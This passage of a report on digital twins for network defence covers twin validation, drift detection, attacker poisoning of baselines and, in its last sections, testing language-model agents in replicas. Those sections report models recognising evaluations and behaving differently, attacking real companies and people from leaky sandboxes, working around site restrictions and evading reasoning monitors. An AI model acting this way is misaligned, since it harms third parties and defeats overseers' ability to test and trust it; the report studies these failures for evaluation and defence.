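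In Liu and David's survey of 22 studies that used twins to train AI, nine never updated the simulator after building it, eleven updated it automatically and two did so on demand. Six described techniques for improving fidelity, such as calibration. The sample is small and mostly from outside security, and many of the studies gave few details about their simulators. Updating a twin is also different from validating it, since a twin can be updated every day without anyone testing its predictions on data it has not yet used.

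The experiments with CSLE and the KTH replica included no comparison with a working network. When researchers have checked a security replica against a real system, they have usually compared only one aspect, as Baiardi and Sammartino did with the number of devices.

### Validating without attacks

Most validation data come from normal operation. As Mertens and Denil point out, this means engineers can compare the twin with the real system only in conditions the system happens to go through, and they can't repeat an event at will to measure how much its outcome varies. For a security twin, these data don't show how the real system behaves under attack.

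This gap matters because the defender's belief in an intrusion depends on the ratio $z(o \mid 1)/z(o \mid 0)$, and data from normal operation can confirm only the denominator.

In the earlier example, high alert counts occurred in 2 percent of the twin's normal intervals and 10 percent of its intrusion intervals. Suppose the live network has the same 2 percent in normal operation, but a real intruder is quieter and causes high counts in only 3 percent of intervals. The twin passes every comparison of normal data and correctly predicts the false-alarm rate. But a defender that acts on two high counts in a row takes 55 minutes on average to detect an intruder in the twin and about nine and a half hours on the live network.

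To check how closely a twin matches the real system during an attack, engineers would need to report its accuracy on attack intervals separately. More normal data would not help, and neither would a single accuracy figure for a validation set that included a handful of attack intervals. Even if reported separately, a few intervals from one intruder would leave a wide margin of error.

Data from normal operation also contain no examples of the defender's emergency actions, such as shutting the gateway to everyone. The twin's predictions of recovery time and customer reactions after such actions therefore depend entirely on the designers' assumptions.

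Engineers can partly check a twin by running the same harmless attack steps on it and on the live network, such as a port scan or a set number of failed logins to a test account, and checking that the resulting alerts match within a tolerance set in advance. This would test the detection system and its background noise together. It would not cover destructive steps or an intruder's choice of what to do next. In plants with fragile controllers, even a scan may be too risky.

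## Keeping the twin current as the system changes

Even a twin that passes every comparison describes the system only as it was when engineers tested it. Afterwards, administrators install patches and add servers, the number of users changes, pumps wear out and sensors lose accuracy. Engineers call such changes drift.

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* distinguishes changes in a model's inputs from changes in how its outputs depend on those inputs, and calls only the second kind "concept drift". If a model takes the number of clients as an input, a busier day changes only its inputs. Hammar's flow-control model doesn't include the number of clients, so a busier day makes its alert probabilities wrong. A patch that changes what a server logs would make both models wrong.

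The agent also causes drift, because it changes the system whenever it blocks an address or resets a controller. The twin has to record the result of each command, which may differ from what the agent intended. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of a mobile phone network. On the testbed, equipment sometimes reported that a command had succeeded when the base station had never applied it.

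Wang and Buyya (2026), in *Darpan*, measured how much accuracy a twin can lose when the system changes. They ran jobs on real machines, from Raspberry Pis to cloud servers, and slowed processors and network links without notifying the twin. After these changes, a twin with a fixed model mispredicted running times by 79 percent on average. The error was 24 percent for a method that used only the eight latest jobs, and 20 percent for a twin that adjusted its model after every job. In a separate test of choosing where to run jobs, an uncalibrated twin did no better than a rule that always used the cloud.

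### Running the validation tests continuously

Engineers can reuse their validation tests while the system runs. In Mertens and Denil's procedure, every routine job that the real system performs serves as an experiment. The twin simulates the same job, and a program raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold. Engineers then re-estimate the model's parameters. If that does not restore the match, the system's structure has probably changed and they need a new model.

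Mertens and Denil tried this on a laboratory crane about half a metre high, which moves a small container sideways like a dockside crane. For each measure of error, they set the threshold at the largest value in ten normal runs. To imitate worn bearings, they raised the top speed in the model by 2 to 20 percent and left the real crane unchanged.

The size of the difference that could be detected depended on the measure. The average relative error in the cart's position revealed a difference of 2 percent, while the root-mean-square error in the same readings revealed only differences of 10 percent or more. A third measure, which divides each error by the spread of repeated simulations, hardly responded. Yet every measure had worked in an earlier test that used a wrong rope length and ran entirely in simulation.

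Ten runs are also too few to set a reliable threshold. If normal runs differ only by chance, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the largest of the previous ten. With that largest value as the threshold, a crane making 200 moves a day would raise about 18 false alarms a day from a single measure.

The correction was less precise than the detection. The crane's real top speed was 0.282 metres per second, but the re-estimated values averaged 0.294, about 4 percent too high. When the estimation started from a lower guess, the average was 0.279, about 1 percent too low.

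### False alarms and delay

A sensitive detector finds drift sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the twin expects high alert counts in 2 percent of normal intervals, and a patch raises the live rate to 6 percent. A program checks each block of 100 intervals, or 50 minutes, and raises a drift alarm if the block contains enough high counts:

| High counts needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the patch |
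|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 7 | 8.5 days | 2.1 hours |
| 9 | 6 months | 5.7 hours |

The best threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. A needless retraining costs some computing time, but a needless investigation takes up staff.

Checking more often does not avoid the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 measurements without drift. A standard test raised a false alarm in about 5 percent of runs when they applied it once at the end, but in 51 percent when they repeated it after every measurement.

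Their own detector keeps a running total of evidence, $E$, that they can check at any time. In the alert example, $E$ starts at 1. Each high count multiplies it by $0.06/0.02 = 3$, and every other interval multiplies it by $0.94/0.98 \approx 0.96$. The detector raises an alarm when $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most $\alpha$. If the change comes just after the total starts, the average delay is roughly

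$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{I}$$

where $I$ is the average growth of $\ln E$ per interval after the change, about 0.027 here. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the delay is about 1.4 hours, and with $\alpha = 0.001$ it is about 2.2 hours. A tenfold reduction in the chance of a false alarm therefore costs about 43 minutes.

The delay can be much longer if the change comes later, because $E$ shrinks while the network is quiet. After one quiet day, it would take about 17 hours of the noisier traffic just to bring $E$ back to 1. The cumulative test for the water tank avoids this problem by never letting its total fall below zero, but as a result it keeps raising false alarms for as long as it runs.

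On a testbed with real network software, Zhang and colleagues changed the traffic once in each of eight runs. In five runs, the detector raised an alarm one measurement after the change. It also caught an unplanned failure of a traffic source. It raised no alarm for the other three changes. One came while the twin was already resynchronising, and the twin's continuous corrections absorbed the other two.

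### Alignment monitoring

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, track how well a probabilistic model predicts a running system. Before each step, the model gives a probability $\hat y(x')$ for every possible next state $x'$. When the real next state $x$ is known, the monitor scores the prediction, for example with the Brier score:

$$\ell(\hat y, x) = \sum_{x'} \big(\hat y(x') - \mathbf{1}\{x' = x\}\big)^2$$

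The term $\mathbf{1}\{x'=x\}$ is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others, so lower scores are better. At each step, the monitor averages the scores and calculates an interval around the average. With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, every interval in the run contains the model's true average expected score at that step. This guarantee holds even if the system changes.

A model's score can get worse because the system has become harder to predict. In the alert example, the model with a 2 percent rate has an expected score of 0.039 before the patch and 0.116 afterwards. But even a perfect model would score 0.113 after the patch, because high counts at a 6 percent rate are harder to predict. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare the model with a reference model on the same data.

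This comparison can be slow when the two models are similar. By their formula, it would take roughly 25,000 intervals, or more than eight days, to show that the 6 percent model is better. That is because the scores differ by only 0.003 on average, while the formula allows for differences of up to 2 in either direction.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on eight simulated systems. When they badly distorted a model's probabilities, the monitor identified the distorted model as worse than the true one after 29 to 52 observations on average. When the probabilities had only small random errors, it needed 71 to 105 observations in five of the systems and reached no conclusion within 1,000 in the other three.

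The method assumes that the monitor can observe the system's full state, whereas a network defender sees only alerts. It also averages over the whole history, so an hour of bad predictions after a month of good ones can barely change the result. A weighted version can emphasize selected states or transitions, such as leaving a condition that the model represents as permanent, but engineers have to choose the weights in advance.

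### Re-estimating the model as the system runs

The simplest response to drift is to repeat the identification and training. *An Online Framework for Adapting Security Policies in Dynamic IT Environments* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) does this with three concurrent processes. The first runs attacks on five emulated twins and records the results. The second fits a new observation function to the last 50 recorded runs. The third trains a strategy on the new model and sends it back to the twins for evaluation.

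They ran the framework for 50 hours on the 31-host network, producing a new model and strategy every ten minutes. The number of clients rose and fell in a regular cycle, and the estimated alert distributions followed it. The strategies scored nearly as well as an ideal defender that knows exactly when an intrusion begins. A strategy from the group's earlier method, which trains only once, got worse as the load changed.

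This is good evidence that a model and a strategy can follow changes in a twin. But only the load changed, and only inside the twin. On a live network, someone or something must first notice a new server or a changed firewall rule and add it to the twin. Hammar and Stadler plan to give the defender more observations, which might let a single strategy handle different loads without retraining.

Any such method has to decide how quickly to forget old data. Suppose each measurement's weight shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. Zhang and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the error in a simple correction model is at most about

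$$C_1(1-\lambda)\,\sigma^2 + \frac{C_2\,\Delta^2}{1-\lambda}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the measurement noise, $\Delta$ is how far the system typically drifts per step, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is large when the model forgets so fast that it follows the noise, and the second when it forgets so slowly that it lags behind the system. The memory lasts about $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, and its best length is proportional to $\sigma/\Delta$. A system that drifts twice as fast therefore calls for half the memory.

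An update can also make a model worse, especially a neural network that must learn from little new data. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a design that keeps the updated model idle until it passes validation. The network twin in *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin* (2025) archives the old model before it installs a new one, so engineers can return to the old one.

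### Adaptive conjectures

A defender using the method of Hammar and colleagues updates the probabilities it assigns to several candidate models instead of retraining. At each step, it picks one model at random according to those probabilities and plans a few steps ahead as if that model were true.

In one simulation, the defender was uncertain whether the network had 9 or 12 clients, and settled on the correct number after 18 steps. In another, the defender's candidate values for the chance that an attack succeeds didn't include the true one, and it settled on those that fit best. The probabilities never settled when the number of clients changed at every step, a case the proof of convergence doesn't cover.

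This method can be slow to react after a long stable period. If the two candidates are a quiet and a noisy network, their odds follow the same arithmetic as the running total $E$. After one quiet day, the noisy candidate would become more probable only after about 17 hours of noisy traffic. If the designers keep each candidate's probability at 5 percent or higher, the switch takes about an hour, but the defender can never be more than 95 percent sure of either candidate.

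Hammar and colleagues also compared their method with Snort on an emulated twin with 64 servers, where the pattern of alerts changed partway through. Their method was among the best at both blocking attack traffic and letting clients through, while each of two fixed Snort settings did well at only one. But the defender had just two candidate patterns, and they were exactly the ones that occurred, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would handle unexpected changes.

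### Correction on real equipment

Zhang and colleagues have since tested a twin that corrects itself against real equipment, though not in network defence. On the testbed with real network software, the corrected twin's average errors in four measurements ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 percent under steady traffic.

A twin could match the system closely and still have the wrong settings. In simulations where Zhang and colleagues knew the true settings, only about four of the eleven settings moved closer to their true values as the match improved. Like the queue model whose two faults cancelled out, such a twin can fail once an agent changes something.

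The program uses the twin's recent errors to decide how far to rely on its predictions. It approves an action only if every outcome within a margin around the twin's prediction is safe, and it widens the margin after a large error. The long-run share of decisions that approve an unsafe action provably stays within a limit the operator sets, even if the system drifts. In one set of simulations with a 30 percent limit, the program approved 47 percent of the safe actions, and 92 percent of the actions it approved were safe.

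The guarantee covers the average over many decisions. With a limit of 10 percent, a program could approve 100 unsafe actions in 1,000 decisions, and all of them could happen during a single attack.

### False data from an attacker

A twin that keeps learning can learn from data an attacker controls. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) describes attackers who alter sensor readings at irregular intervals and keep the altered values close to the real ones. If the twin also sends commands to the plant, attackers who corrupt the twin can manipulate the plant through it.

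On a computer network, an attacker may be able to change what the twin treats as normal without forging any data. Suppose high alert counts occur in 2 percent of normal intervals, and an attacker causes about 115 more a day with port scans from outside. The rate rises to 6 percent, and a twin that re-estimates it will treat the new rate as normal. In the earlier example, the defender then needs six high counts in a row, instead of two, before it blocks traffic. If a real intrusion causes high counts in 10 percent of intervals, six in a row take more than a year on average, compared with 55 minutes for two.

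Suhail and colleagues propose, but did not test, strict access control and a tamper-resistant record of where each piece of data came from and who changed it. Such a record would help expose someone who edits stored data, but it would accept readings that an attacker had falsified at the sensor. It would also accept the port scans, because they are real traffic. Wang and Buyya update their twin only with measurements from the real system, which stops it from learning from its own predictions but not from forged measurements.

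Designers can also limit how far updates may move the model from values that engineers measured under supervision. Tightening this limit reduces how much an attacker can distort the model, but it also blocks more legitimate changes.

### An intrusion that becomes normal

A twin's baseline can also be wrong when the recorded data are accurate. If an intruder is already on the network when engineers record "normal" operation, the baseline will include the intruder's activity. With the same rates as before, an intruder present for half of the recording would raise the estimated normal rate from 2 to 6 percent. An intruder present throughout would raise it to 10 percent, the same as the rate during an intrusion, so a high count would no longer be evidence of an intrusion.

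The 2022 experiment at KTH avoided this because the researchers launched every attack themselves. The problem would return if engineers adjusted the twin's background traffic to match a live network that already had an intruder.

If recent data include an intruder's behaviour, testing an updated model on those data before using it gives no protection. The new model will predict them better than the old one because it has learned that behaviour.

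One way to keep an intruder's activity out of the twin is to hold new data back for several weeks, so staff have time to find an intrusion before the twin learns from it. But some intruders stay longer than that, and the delay keeps the twin several weeks out of date. Another way is to accept a change only if it matches a recorded cause, such as a patch or a new server. This takes staff time, and an intruder can evade this check by acting during scheduled maintenance.

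A twin that follows a fixed specification, like the candy production line's twin, cannot absorb an intrusion in this way. But it raises an alarm after every authorised change that alters the system's behaviour, until someone updates the specification.

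## Testing language-model agents in replicas

The agents described so far learned their strategies by practising in a model or replica of a system. A general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, has learned from a vast amount of text before it connects to a replica. It may have learned about a server's software from manuals and bug reports, including behaviour that the replica leaves out. Such an agent can't learn a bad habit from a fault in the replica, as an agent can from a faulty simulator during reinforcement learning, but the fault can still distort its test score.

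The defender in the KTH replica chooses from seven actions, so its designers had to get only seven kinds of response right. A language model, however, can type any command, and the replica has to respond as the real machine would. An emulated twin can do this for any software it runs, but a simulator with a fixed list of actions can't. Some testers therefore have a second language model make up the output of every command. The commands never run, so they can't damage anything, but the output is only as accurate as the second model's guesses.

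A language model may also detect that its environment is artificial. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs. Although the institute had taken steps to hide where the agent was running, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

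### Trying a response on a copy first

Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, use a twin to help a language model repair a network after an intrusion. The model proposes commands, and a program tries them on a copy of the affected system before anyone runs them on the original. The method works as follows:

1. The language model reads the logs and alerts and names the techniques the intruder probably used. It does this ten times, and the program keeps the techniques that appear in more than half of the answers.
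2. The program tests these techniques in the twin on each connection between servers. The results give the probability that an intruder could spread along that connection.
3. A planner simulates the spread of the attack and chooses the order in which to repair the servers.
4. For the first server in that order, the language model proposes several commands. It also writes out several possible continuations of each, up to full recovery.
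5. The program picks the command with the lowest expected cost, runs it in the twin and gives the output to the model, which updates its belief about the state of the system.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the server has gone through six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the intruder, closing the weakness and restoring service. If $q_1, \dots, q_M$ are the continuations that start with command $a$, its expected cost is

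$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\sum_{a' \in q_j} c(a')$$

where $c(a')$ is the time that command $a'$ takes in the twin, or infinity if it does not work there. Under this formula, one failed command in any continuation rules out the first command, even if that command was sound.

The language model is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware. Gao, Li and Hammar trained it further on 68,000 incidents and the responses to them. Their twin has five servers in containers, a gateway that runs Snort, and a client machine that launches the attacks. Three scripted attacks compromised three, four and five servers, respectively.

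Over 50 runs, the method fully recovered the network about 90 percent of the time in each scenario. Four much larger general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75 percent. Two earlier response methods, one of which plans ahead in a similar way but doesn't test its commands in a twin, recovered it in 50 to 65 percent of runs. The new method's commands also took about 15 percent less time to run than the general models' commands. That figure excludes the time spent planning, running the language model and testing commands in the twin, which a company would also have to wait for during a real incident.

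This is good evidence that trying commands first removes many that would fail. But the same twin both filtered and scored the commands, so the 90 percent figure does not include failures caused by differences between a twin and its original. Gao, Li and Hammar report no trial on a live system, where a command could fail because an administrator had changed a password since the copy was made, or because the intruder was still active and undid the repair. They measured recovery and running time, but not how many ordinary users a response would disturb.

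A wrong diagnosis could also mislead the planner. After the attack on three servers, the model estimated only a 58 percent probability that each of the two untouched servers was safe. If the model identifies the wrong techniques in step 1, the program tests the wrong attacks in step 2, so testing in the twin can't correct the mistake.

### What attack scores support

Testers also use replicas to measure how well general models can attack networks. These replicas usually represent a typical company or plant rather than a particular one, so they are not digital twins in the sense used here. UK AISI's two main ranges are a corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and an industrial control system where it takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges.

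In May 2026, UK AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

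These results show that a model can carry out a complete long attack on a network of this design. They are much less informative about how often it would succeed, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, even on the same range. In the seven-model comparison, performance also rose with the computing power used for each attempt, without levelling off. A score therefore applies to a particular computing budget, and an attacker with more money might do better. Whether the results carry over to a live network also depends on its defenders, since an attempt that sets off hundreds of alerts can count as a success in a range where nobody responds to them.

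Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory represents a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, operator software, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The testers told the models only which parts of the network were in scope. The models met all eight objectives, including moving the arm, and one run went from the outer perimeter to the zone that controls production in just over 16 minutes. The models had to pause for human approval before causing any physical movement.

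The laboratory had firewalls, separate network zones and security software on its machines. These slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found a way around them. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. An emulated controller might not have reproduced either obstacle.

Because this test used real hardware, it is stronger evidence about industrial equipment than a test in software. The models reached all eight objectives, but that doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. They also relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so the results apply best to plants with similar weaknesses. The 16-minute run suggests that people might respond too slowly, but measuring that would require a trial with a security team on duty.

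A test without a replica supports even weaker conclusions. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts, but no device received a command from any of the plans.

A model's failure in a replica is weaker evidence than its success, since the cause may be a small budget or a poor harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Booz Allen had earlier tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the unit of risk is the model together with its harness, tools and autonomy.

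### Does the test rank agents correctly?

To check whether a replica predicts live performance, testers can run several agents in both the replica and the live system and compare the results. Robotics researchers check simulators this way. Kadian and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy of it and ran nine navigation programs in the copy and on a real robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, largely because the programs had learned to slide along simulated walls in a way the robot could not. Adjusting the simulator raised the correlation to 0.84.

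Rank correlation uses only the order of the agents. In an invented example, five defending agents each face many staged attacks in a twin and 40 on the live network:

| Agent | Contained in the twin | Rank | Contained live, out of 40 | Rank | Difference in rank $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 25 (62.5%) | 2 | −1 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 28 (70%) | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 3 | 22 (55%) | 4 | −1 |
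| D | 71% | 4 | 23 (57.5%) | 3 | 1 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 16 (40%) | 5 | 0 |

With $n$ agents and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

A value of 1 means the same order in both places, 0 means no overall relation and −1 means the reverse order. With only five agents, a twin that ranked them at random would score 0.8 or more about once in 15 attempts, because 8 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation that high. The result also depends on which agents are included. Without E, which is clearly the weakest, the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

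The live ranks are uncertain too. A and B differ by three attacks out of 40, which could easily be due to chance, so the twin's ranking of A first may be correct. Even if the ranking is good, the twin's scores are too high, averaging 79 percent against 57 percent live. An operator could therefore use this twin to reject agent E but not to predict how many intrusions would get through.

No published study of a security twin appears to have made this comparison with a live network. The closest experiments move agents between two artificial environments. In the test by Standen and colleagues, for example, all 21 attack agents had succeeded in the simulator, so there was no simulator ranking to compare. The comparison in the table would need 200 live exercises, and Booz Allen's experience suggests repeating it whenever the harness changes.

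### Combining many twin trials with a few live ones

A cheaper approach is to estimate one agent's live performance by correcting its score in the twin. Statisticians call a general form of this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the agent faces $N$ staged attacks in the twin, with results $T_i$ of 1 for an attack it contains and 0 otherwise. It then faces $n$ further attacks in both places, with results $R_j$ on the live network and $T'_j$ in the twin. The estimated live success rate is

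$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(R_j - T'_j\big)$$

The first term is the score in the twin, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the two places. The 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{R-T}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the results in the twin and $\sigma_{R-T}$ that of the differences.

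Suppose an agent contains 76 percent of 2,000 attacks in the twin. In 40 paired exercises, it contains 32 attacks in the twin and 26 on the live network. It succeeds only in the twin in seven of these exercises and only on the live network in one. The success rate in the paired exercises is therefore 15 percentage points lower on the live network. Subtracting this difference from 76 percent gives an estimated live rate of 61 percent, with a margin of 13 points. The live exercises alone would give 65 percent, with a margin of 15 points.

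The gain is small because this twin often gives the wrong result for an individual attack. If the twin and live results differed in only four exercises, and in three of those the attack succeeded only in the twin, the margin would fall to about 10 points. The 40 live exercises would then provide as much information as about 75 without the twin.

The correction works even if the twin is badly wrong, but a poor twin can make the margin of error wider than it would be with live exercises alone. To avoid this, statisticians can give the twin's results less weight. The method requires the live exercises to be a random sample of the attacks the operator wants to know about. If safety rules limit the exercises to harmless steps, the estimate covers only those steps. This approach seems untried for security twins. A company could start with the harmless staged attacks that engineers already use to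 compare a twin with its network.

### When an agent suspects a test

Both methods assume that the agent behaves the same whether or not it can tell it is in a replica. That assumption is increasingly doubtful for language models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

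Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, distinguish two suspicions that can bias a test in opposite directions. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may take harmful actions it would avoid on a real system, which leads testers to overestimate the danger. They will underestimate it if the model behaves unusually well, as it may when it concludes that someone is testing its conduct.

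Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to parties outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent or less for the other six, including zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. But in 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its rate on a real network could be quite different. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5 but also recognised the purpose of the test far more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

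The second bias could be large. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of runs in a replica, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2 percent. If it suspects one in only 20 percent of runs in real use, the rate there will be 8 percent, four times as high.

Testers could analyze only the runs in which the model doesn't suspect it is being tested, but models don't always write down their suspicion. In the tests that IAPS cites, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The runs that remain may also differ from the excluded ones in other ways, such as having more realistic scenarios.

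Asking a model what it would do does not replace testing it either. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated an incident from July 2026 in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clearer that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

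This experiment also rebuilds a test from a log of earlier activity. The agent starts partway through a recorded task, with a real history of commands and results, so there are fewer signs that the setting is artificial than in an invented scenario. The same approach could use logs of an agent's ordinary work on a company network, but the tests would cover only situations that had already come up.

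A recorded log is valid only until the agent does something new. After that, a simulator or an emulated twin has to provide the responses, and the agent may notice the change. Järviniemi and colleagues used a language model to generate the responses, and excluded GPT-6 Astra's results from this experiment because that model recognised the simulation too often. A twin that runs the real software should give more convincing responses, but their experiment did not test one.

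Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, because in the original incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

### When a replica is not sealed

That incident happened because the replica was connected to the internet, which UK AISI had allowed so that the agents could download tools and work under realistic conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert from general security monitoring, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and there was no monitoring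 designed for the test to catch it sooner.

Other leaks were accidental. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude couldn't reach the fictional target, it attacked the real company and obtained data from its systems. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran.

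Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that some models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also found a fourth incident. A monitoring program that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

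The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on others. Some cases involved sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

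A twin of a particular network carries an additional risk because it contains the real network's addresses and passwords. If a path to the outside stays open, a command meant for the copy could reach the original and work there. For example, an agent testing whether it can safely shut down a mail server could shut down the company's actual mail. Engineers can reduce this risk by replacing the passwords and keys in the copy, blocking every route to the original, and checking those blocks from inside the twin before an agent starts.

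Clear instructions about which systems are in scope also help, but they can't stop an agent from reaching other systems. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves. Telling an agent that everything around it is simulated may make a leak more dangerous, because the agent can then dismiss signs that a system is real.

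Sealing a twin also makes it less realistic. Software on a real network regularly contacts outside services to get updates, look up domain names and check security certificates, and a language model may notice when those services are missing. Engineers can run local copies of the services an agent needs, but the agent may recognise the copies. In one of the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 correctly concluded from GitHub's responses that the site was an imitation, and in another it wrongly concluded from a security certificate that the site was real.
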